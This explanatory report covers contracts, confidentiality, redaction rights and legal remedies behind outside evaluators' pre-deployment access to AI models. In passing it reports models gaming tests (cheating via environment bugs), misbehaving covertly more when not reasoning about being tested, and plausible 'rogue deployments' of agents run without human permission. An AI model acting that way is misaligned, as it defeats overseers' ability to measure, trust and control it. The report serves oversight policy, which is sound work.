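# Contracts, courts and reputation behind outside access to unreleased AI models, and why they stop short between the United States and China

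## What does outside access to an unreleased AI model involve, and what can go wrong?

Before an AI company releases a large model to customers or the public, it may let outside evaluators test it, which is usually called pre-deployment access. Evaluators are people or organisations, separate from the developer, that test the model or check the developer's claims about it. Some are private organisations, such as METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems. Others are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Evaluators test whether the model could help cause large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks, and try to get round its safeguards.

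The developer guards the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, most closely. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Some developers publish their weights anyway, and anyone can download and test these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers, and customers can reach the model only through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. These developers withhold the weights for commercial reasons, because they embody years of costly research, and for safety, because a criminal could retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

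Sending a model's weights to outsiders is risky, even when the group is vetted. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Developers therefore normally offer structured access, which lets outsiders use or study the model under set conditions while the developer keeps the model itself.

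### From queries to internals

Those conditions vary widely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

An evaluator with black-box access sends inputs and reads outputs, but the developer can still provide much more than a customer gets. It may supply checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training, or switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. It may also supply a helpful-only model, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as one that answers any request, even a harmful one. Or it may show the raw chain of thought, the working text a model generates before its final answer. All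 of this helps because a refusal alone does not show whether the model is able to do what was asked.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. The evaluator can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen data, to see whether a dangerous ability surfaces. The evaluator can also read log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, and use them to estimate, without drawing thousands of samples, how often a behaviour would occur. Someone could also analyse the log-probabilities to work out the model's size and design.

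White-box access lets an evaluator inspect a model's activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (how the result would shift if the weights changed slightly), and fine-tune the model towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing. The evaluator can do this through a specially built API or on the developer's premises, so the weights can stay with the developer.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these depths with how much information the developer discloses. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information about matters such as training data, safeguards and internal test results. In January 2026 they thought developers could clearly provide AL2, and they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed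 model. The labels are not yet standard, so a contract that uses them needs to define them. For example, Hurel and colleagues place access to the raw chain of thought at AL2, while the original taxonomy places it at AL1.

The case for deeper access is stronger now because many recent models behave differently when their input looks like a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's reasoning text. Removing passages that speculated about a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in wider access, but nobody could run this experiment through an ordinary API.

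Actual tests have spanned this range. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 hard software tasks through an API, with a little extra information from the company, and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR (2026) also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month, with access to the final checkpoint, to a version without safeguards and to the raw chain of thought. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models.

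Outside evaluators often lack time most of all. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators had less time in the cases collected in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation made with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, and UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

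### What the developer fears

Before launch, even basic facts about a model are sensitive, including its existence, capabilities and release date. METR (2026) describes its confidentiality rules, which limit such facts to the researchers directly involved. They refer to the model by a codename like "playful-panda" even when both speakers know which model it means. METR's list of easy slips includes calendar entries visible on meeting-room displays and bets on public prediction markets. A denial can also leak information, because a researcher who confirms having no access to one company's model narrows down whose model it might be.

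Knowledge of a developer's methods is harder to contain. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them, a risk that Charnock and colleagues list alongside deliberate theft. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for what they call capability reconstruction, in which a rival learns enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model.

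A model can be copied without access to its internals. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers to a very large number of questions and trains another model on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. An evaluator who can only query a model could try the same thing.

Evaluators also deliberately look for weaknesses, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. A jailbreak found during testing may still work on the released product. A malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only version to prepare a cyberattack without needing a jailbreak.

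Finally, the developer bears the consequences of what the evaluator reports. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on one choice of method. METR measures the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment. The result was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published both figures and said neither was robust. A careless or hostile evaluator could have made either figure its headline result.

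Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical. Most of their real examples do not involve the evaluation of unreleased models, and LLaMA is the nearest case. But the public record of incidents is sparse, so the lack of a known betrayal is weak evidence that none has happened.

### What the evaluator fears

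The obvious worry is that the developer will censor the evaluator's findings, and the record is mixed. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. The developer's fear of losing its methods and the evaluator's fear of censorship thus concerned the same passages.

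Other cases went more smoothly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic cut nothing. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, examined five redactions, and judged that disclosure would have done the company some harm without adding much to public knowledge of the risk. Readers cannot check that judgment because they cannot see the redacted text.

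A developer can also withdraw an evaluator's access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Even without an explicit threat, an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one.

Outside evaluators therefore fear lending a respected name to a test too shallow or too constrained to find much. METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

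### What technical controls can and cannot reach

Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, sort protections into technical, procedural and contractual ones. The table applies that division to the developer's fears.

| Fear | What technical controls can do | What still rests on a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Keep them on the developer's servers or in a sealed computing environment | Little, unless the evaluator handles the weights directly |
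| Copying from outputs | Limit the rate of queries, log them, restrict access to the agreed task | The evaluator deletes saved answers and does not train on them |
| Access after the test | Make credentials expire automatically | Little |
| Leaked abilities or dates | Restrict who can log in | Everyone who knows keeps quiet |
| Methods reaching a rival | Show documents only in a monitored room | Staff do not use what they remember |
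| Misuse of a weakness | Isolate the test environment, record what happens in it | The evaluator tells only the developer |
| An unfair report | Nothing | The evaluator reports accurately and respects the agreed review |

Technical controls have drawbacks even when they work. Tight query limits can leave an evaluator with too few samples for a statistically sound result. Logs help a developer spot copying, but they also expose the evaluator's test questions. OpenAI offers testers zero data retention where they need it, but that leaves no logs to prove a breach later.

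Secure rooms reduce the risk of leaks but do not eliminate it. In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This makes it much harder to take files, but the six people also see more, and laptop controls cannot stop them from remembering a training method or repeating it to others.

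Technical controls offer the evaluator almost no protection. They do not prevent censorship, and a developer that issues expiring credentials can also cancel them early.

Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer alone and every contractual control to both parties. A developer can set a query limit without trusting anyone, but it can rely on a contract only if it has some reason to expect the other party to keep it. Their framework covers only private evaluators and leaves out government ones, where such a reason is hardest to provide.

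### A two-week test

Suppose a nonprofit assigns a researcher, Lena, to test an unreleased model for ten working days, a realistic length given that METR spent two weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025.

Before she starts, Lena signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids her to pass on confidential information or use it for other purposes. The developer then tells her the model's name and launch date, and relies on her to keep them secret (promise 1). On Monday she receives credentials that work only on approved devices and expire at the end of the second week. Software enforces both limits, but not her promise to keep colleagues outside the project away from her screen (promise 2).

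For the rest of the first week, she runs tasks on the ordinary version and on a helpful-only one. The developer's servers count her queries, but she saves the answers on her employer's machines, and the developer trusts the nonprofit to store them safely, delete them on time and not train any models on them (promise 3).

On the second Monday, an engineer explains to her how the safety filter works so that she can design a harder test. Her employer also evaluates models from one of the developer's competitors, and she must not use the explanation in that work (promise 4). Two days later she finds a wording that defeats the filter. The developer may be able to see what she typed in the log, but not whether she also copied it into a notebook. It relies on her to report the weakness promptly and to tell no one else (promise 5).

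That evening a friend at a rival company asks what she is working on. To keep Promise 1, she has to get through an awkward silence without revealing anything. METR puts new staff through mock questioning to prepare them for situations like this.

On Friday her access ends and she writes her report. The developer has a right of prepublication review, which lets it read the draft and ask for changes or a delay. A redaction right is narrower and lets the developer remove only specified confidential details, not change the findings. Either way, the developer relies on Lena to submit the draft first and honour the agreed cuts (promise 6). Lena relies on the developer's promise not to use confidentiality as a pretext for softening her conclusions. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, METR had only an informal understanding with OpenAI on that point.

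A year later Lena takes a job with the rival. Her credentials stopped working long ago, and the developer relies on her to keep quiet about the filter and anything else she learned (promise 7).

A contract, the courts and reputation back these promises. A court can punish a breach if it has jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the people, companies or dispute involved. Reputation matters because Lena's employer wants to test the next model and the developer wants an evaluator whom others believe. If that mutual interest is strong enough, the arrangement becomes a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps because it would lose more in future dealings by breaking it than it would gain now.

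All three become less certain if Lena works for a foreign government. Sovereign immunity, the rule that usually shields a state from suit in another state's courts, may put her employer out of reach. The government of the country where the developer is based may also have to give permission before the test begins, under export controls on sending specified technology to foreign countries or persons. Which of the mechanisms that back Lena's promises have an equivalent between states? And why has no developer in the United States or China publicly offered pre-deployment access to the other country's government evaluators?

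## What do today's access agreements say?

Developers and evaluators keep most contracts for tests like Lena's secret. The public knows their terms mainly from announcements and from notes at the start of evaluators' reports. These accounts are incomplete because both parties choose what to disclose and expect to keep working together. They give the most detail on access and publication, which critics ask about most. The clauses that would matter in a lawsuit, such as those on damages and choice of law, are unpublished.

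The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) announced that it had advised METR on the agreements behind its Frontier Risk Report. An evaluator needs such an agreement only when the developer controls something the evaluator wants. METR lists 15 evaluations since 2023, 12 in partnership with developers and three without any company involvement. Those three covered DeepSeek models and the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, all with weights that anyone can download. METR had no confidentiality obligations in those evaluations, and no company could edit its findings, but it had to wait until the models were released.

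### Confidentiality and permitted use

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a "standard NDA". Such an agreement normally defines what is confidential, states the purpose for which the recipient may use it, and exempts anything that is or becomes public. METR's account fits this pattern, since METR may freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depend only on information now public. The duty of confidentiality soon ends for some secrets, such as the model's name and abilities, because the developer announces them at launch. Training methods usually stay secret, so an evaluator who has learned them must keep them confidential for as long as the contract requires.

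OpenAI's embedded assessors are outside staff who work within the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for its team: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

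Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the narrowest published brief. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI itself uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A narrow brief limits what the assessor sees and makes other uses of the material easier to recognise as a breach. It also largely determines in advance what the assessor can find, so the right to publish refusals matters.

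An NDA binds METR as an organisation, but whether its staff comply depends largely on METR's own rules, which it described in February 2026. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and labels Slack channels and documents so that staff don't have to remember the level. Unreleased models belong at the strict end, and staff discuss them only by codename. Only the researchers on a given evaluation can generate or read the model's answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's testing code that other staff cannot open.

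The rules also cover casual talk about AI companies. METR staff may say that one company's model outperformed another's on a METR test, or that a company's safety policy lacks a certain component, if public information supports the statement. METR asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has a model close to a certain ability. This is probably because listeners know the speaker may have used unreleased models, and could mistake even a remark based on public facts for inside knowledge.

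METR also logs slips and near-misses and reviews them afterwards. Its security measures helped it obtain a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor checks whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II audit would test whether the controls had worked over a period of months. METR notes that its measures may change, so a developer that wants them to be binding has to write them into the contract.

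### Named staff and security duties

Developers want a say in which outsiders get access. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months, and Anthropic admitted six from METR. Small named teams make a leak easier to trace. They also give the developer a way to keep out a reviewer it dislikes, although Transluce does not list a person's opinions among the grounds for screening.

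OpenAI restricts which of its own employees the assessors can talk to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

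This rule helps developers protect their secrets, since an engineer chatting over lunch might otherwise reveal a training method unrelated to the assessment. But it also makes it hard for a worried employee to approach an assessor discreetly, and a document review cannot fully replace that kind of conversation.

Security duties depend on where the work takes place. When METR tests a model from its own office, it has to protect the developer's information itself. It restricts access to approved devices, controls which software they can run, and streams most activity logs to a system that looks for signs of intrusion. Alerts still unresolved after 12 hours are escalated automatically, and METR tests its security at least once a year. When evaluators are embedded with the developer, the developer takes on much of this work. OpenAI will give Transluce's staff devices, infrastructure and temporary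 workspace, so it has less need to trust Transluce to store and delete information properly. In exchange, the evaluator loses some privacy for its own methods.

The parties also disclose rules on money. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access and usage credits. OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing but not for its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's fourth embedded assessor, Goodfire, shows why such rules are needed. The company studies the internal workings of models, and OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a press report that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first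 phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually bar someone from certain jobs or assignments for a time after the work ends.

### Who controls the report?

Publication terms changed a good deal during 2026. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response. Anthropic had a broader veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not use it. After the company commented, METR made only small changes, some of which improved the method. METR had negotiated that engagement before Anthropic announced its new terms.

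METR had already tried a looser design in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their models and non-public information about the models' capabilities, the pace of progress, and how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

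The design lets the companies control which non-public facts about them are published, but not what METR concludes, and METR did publish an unwelcome conclusion. It found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But the companies kept considerable influence. They could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting detail was removed without any note. METR also softened its approach in places to protect its working relationships.

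Participants could leave silently at any point before they approved the release of non-public information. METR allowed this to encourage companies to join an untested process. As a result, readers of the finished report cannot rule out that a fifth company began the exercise, disliked what METR found and left.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further, giving METR's six embedded employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams and letting METR publish its findings without a veto, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories that the parties define beforehand. But it decides whether a passage falls within a category, so it could still remove a lot by reading "sensitive" broadly. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether the findings depended significantly on it. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators,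 and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The terms that followed in November give less, as Transluce openly says, but they still have some strengths. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to cut confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may describe the effect of the cuts. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. It is independent of the company's management, but it is not a neutral arbitrator because it belongs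 to the foundation's board.

Some of OpenAI's restrictions go beyond ordinary redaction. For example, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by people who misunderstood the facts, but it also lets the company keep accurate but awkward remarks out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

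The other restriction applies to unreleased models. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will see any results related to internal-only models, but Transluce cannot publish them. If a model never reaches customers, this restriction may last indefinitely, even though the Frontier Risk Report found that a powerful model used inside a company can pose risks of its own.

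OpenAI may also ask an assessor to delay publication. The practice comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw commonly gives the manufacturer time to fix it before publishing. The same reasoning applies to a new jailbreak. A finding about whether a model is safe to release is different, because a few weeks' delay could push publication past the release.

### What readers lose when developers withhold evidence

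Anthropic says it withholds some evidence from the public because certain details could help malicious actors and others, such as information about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions, so readers have to rely on the evaluators' judgment without seeing the material behind it.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, which contained examples that the company had left out of the public version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. However, the unpublished examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

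In METR's view, someone who had read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. METR's review shows the direction of the error, but without the examples, outsiders can't tell how large the error is or whether METR interpreted the examples correctly. A count of redactions in evaluators' reports would have missed the problem, because Anthropic cut nothing from METR's text and had made the relevant cuts earlier, in its own document.

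A dispute followed in November over how Anthropic had reported the speed-up of its research through AI. Its public report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Brinsa is a consultant, not a specialist in evaluation, but the example is easy to follow. "Less than two" and "roughly two" are both true of 1.97, but only someone with the private report could see how close the estimate was to two.

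METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with the company in public. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. So a reviewer can publish an adverse finding even when the company has a right to redact. But in METR's parallel assessment of Anthropic's research speed, some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what the company wanted to hide.

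Legislators have met the same limit. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the omitted information was too sensitive to share, even with the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Six METR employees could see more than a parliamentary committee because Anthropic had a contract with their employer and had chosen to give them access.

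Cotra (2026) objects more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that relying on evaluators' opaque judgment will hinder the development of proper safety standards. Cotra notes that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that the methods for measuring loss of control are immature. The objection seems right for questions on which experts still disagree about what the evidence means. But a trusted witness may be enough for a simpler question, such as whether a company ran the test it claims to have run.

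### Ending the arrangement

OpenAI's pilot with Transluce is fixed at six weeks, and its pilot with Apollo Research at four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, so Transluce has little to rely on if OpenAI changes its mind. Even a government evaluator can lose access partway through, as happened when UK AISI's access was interrupted.

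An evaluator normally still has duties after the developer stops providing access. An NDA would be of little use if the recipient could publish everything on the day the test ended, so such contracts commonly keep the duty of confidence in force for a number of years, or for as long as the information remains a trade secret. But an evaluator can negotiate the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research calls an essential part of its pilot. That right should allow Apollo to tell readers if OpenAI cut the work short, which the silent exit from METR's earlier pilot would have prevented.

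### Agreements with the developer's own government

CAISI has agreements with five US developers. The earliest are memoranda of understanding that it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. They provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to test models and reduce their risks. Parties often use such memoranda to record their intentions without creating obligations that a court could enforce. The government has published some results. In November 2024, the US institute and its British counterpart released findings from their joint pre-launch test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

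In June 2026 the US government also set up a voluntary programme of pre-release review. Developers can legally stay out of it, and out of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling that pledge. A company that backed out would suffer politically, but no evaluator could use the pledge to demand access.

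Once federal officials have seen a trade secret, however, the law requires them to protect it. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose trade secrets learned on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure. It also covers information about a company's processes and operations. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their jobs.

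Unlike Lena, a CAISI scientist has this duty even if the agreement with the developer is vague or unenforceable, and can be prosecuted for breaching it. But prosecutors have seldom used the statute. It reads most naturally as covering people who are still in office, so an official who moves to industry and talks a year later may fall under other trade-secret laws instead. Most outside contractors are not federal employees, so CAISI would have to bind them by contract. The statute also does not stop an agency from sharing information with another agency legally authorized to receive it, so a developer that shows a model to CAISI cannot assume that only CAISI will learn about it.

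Another risk is that almost anyone, including a competitor or a foreign citizen, can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer therefore has good reason to get that assurance in writing, even in a memorandum that creates no other enforceable duty.

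The exemption permits an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act generally does, because an official who releases a protected trade secret without other legal authority commits a crime. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies must also normally notify a company before releasing material it has marked as confidential, which gives the company time to object. CAISI's own test results are harder to protect because the agency produced them itself, though less so where they would reveal something the developer supplied. Congress is in a stronger position than Byrne's committee because agencies cannot use the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions to withhold records from it.

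In the United States, a developer chooses whether to let the federal government test a model before release, but the officials who test it are legally bound to secrecy. Private arrangements are similar in that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted evaluators voluntarily and kept much of their discretion over access, while the evaluators took on binding duties. Private evaluators owe secrecy under a contract, whereas federal officials owe it under the Trade Secrets Act. That criminal statute applies only to people in the service of the United States, so a British or Chinese official would owe an American developer nothing under it.

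The table lists the main arrangements. If one party breaches a private arrangement, the injured party could normally bring a contract claim, but what else the contracts provide for in that case is secret.

| Arrangement | Who may publish | Who may redact or block | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR, with OpenAI's approval | OpenAI, where the text depends on non-public information | Contract claim under the NDA |
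| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR, without approval of the public report | Each developer, for its own non-public information | Contract claim; leaving silently was no breach |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Anthropic, for any part | Contract claim |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR, without a veto | Anthropic, within agreed categories that it interprets | Contract claim |
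| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Transluce, except on internal-only models | OpenAI may request redactions | Disputes over terms go to executives and a board committee; otherwise a contract claim |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo Research, with limits on what employees tell it | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Contract claim |
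| CAISI's agreements with five developers | CAISI, except for protected secrets | Federal law bars officials from disclosing trade secrets | An official risks a fine, prison and dismissal |
| US voluntary review programme, from June 2026 | Federal agencies, except for protected secrets | Same federal law | Same penalties for officials; none for a developer that stays out |
| Tests of open-weight models after release | Anyone | Nobody | No access agreement to breach |

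## What can a court do when an access agreement is broken?

Suppose Lena, the nonprofit's researcher, tells a rival company how the developer's safety filter works. Under US law, the developer could ask for an injunction, claim damages for breach of contract, sue under trade-secret law, or report her to prosecutors.

### From injunctions to prison

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys risks a fine or jail for contempt. It is most useful before a secret has spread. A developer that learns of a planned leak can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, which may come within a day. To keep the order in force until trial, the developer must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. Judges often accept that money cannot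 repair the loss of a trade secret.

An injunction is much harder to get against someone who received the secret but never signed the contract. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a website owner had obtained confidential Ford documents, some of them from employees who had no right to pass them on. The judge declined to forbid publication because the First Amendment makes such orders very hard to justify. Other courts need not follow that ruling, but a developer would face the same argument if Lena's notes reached a journalist.

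Damages for breach of contract are meant to compensate the developer for its loss, which it has to prove with reasonable certainty. That is difficult here, because the rival might have worked out the filter's design within a few months anyway. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but American courts enforce it only if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, and strike it out if it is plainly a punishment. A developer therefore cannot deter a breach simply by writing a billion-dollar penalty into its NDA.

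In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court avoided the problem of measuring loss. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book on the fall of Saigon without the prepublication review his contract required. The Court awarded the government everything he earned from the book, even though the government did not claim in court that it contained classified information. This remedy would do little against a nonprofit that breaks a review clause, because nonprofits normally publish their reports for free.

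Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can sue in federal court if the information is valuable because others do not know it and the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Expiring credentials, access limited to named staff, and the NDA all help the developer prove it took those steps. The developer can also sue the rival, which signed nothing, if the rival knew or should have known that Lena was breaking a duty. The court can award the developer's loss plus any gain to the rival not already counted in that loss. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in addition.

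Such cases can take many years. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired three engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office in 2008, and they brought thousands of confidential files with them. By the time a Chicago jury awarded Motorola about $765 million in 2020, Hytera had been selling radios based on Motorola's technology for years. Judges later reduced the award.

Individuals can also go to prison under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, for up to ten years for stealing trade secrets and up to 15 if they intend to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under both provisions for taking files on the company's AI supercomputers. According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files in May 2022, and Google started to discover this in December 2023. Prosecutors decide whether to bring such a case, and they must prove intent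 beyond reasonable doubt, so a careless remark would not be enough to convict someone.

None of these remedies makes the information secret again. A court can order the rival to delete its files, and it can bar the rival from using a method for a period equal to the development time the theft would have saved. But it cannot make engineers forget what they have read, and it could not have recalled every copy of LLaMA's weights shared over BitTorrent.

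An evaluator has even less to gain from a lawsuit. If a developer cut a finding that the contract entitled METR to publish, METR would struggle to show a financial loss, because it accepts no payment for its evaluations. The harm would be to readers, who are not parties to the contract. METR could ask a judge to declare that it may publish, but the ruling might come long after the model's release.

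### How large would the penalty have to be?

A remedy that comes too late to save one secret may still protect the next by deterring others. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard analysis in 1968. It treats a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. For an access agreement, the threat of a penalty deters a breach if

*probability of detection × probability of enforcement × penalty > gain from the breach*

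Enforcement here means that a court imposes the penalty and the developer collects it. In a hypothetical case, a breach would bring a gain of $50 million, the developer has a 50% chance of detecting it, and a detected breach has an 80% chance of enforcement. The overall chance of enforcement is then 40%, so to deter a breach the penalty must exceed $50 million ÷ 0.4, or $125 million. If the chance of enforcement after detection falls to 2%, the overall chance falls to 1% and the penalty must exceed $5 billion.

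On paper, American law can just about reach the lower figure of $125 million. If a court found that a wilful breach had brought a gain of $50 million, it could award that sum plus as much as $100 million more under the trade-secrets statute. But many nonprofits could not pay $125 million, and lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". An evaluator with $20 million in assets cannot lose more than that, however large the judgment. With the same probabilities, its expected loss is at most $8 million, so a bigger gain would still be tempting.

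These numbers may exaggerate the temptation, because a nonprofit that sells no AI models has little use for a training method. Lena herself might gain only a better-paid job. If the job were worth an extra $100,000 to her, a penalty above $250,000 would satisfy the condition and might well deter her. She would also fear prison, legal bills and the end of her career, which damages do not include. But a 0.5 chance of detection is a high estimate when the leak is an idea that someone remembers and repeats. At 0.05, the penalty for a $50 million breach would have to exceed $1.25 billion even with good courts.

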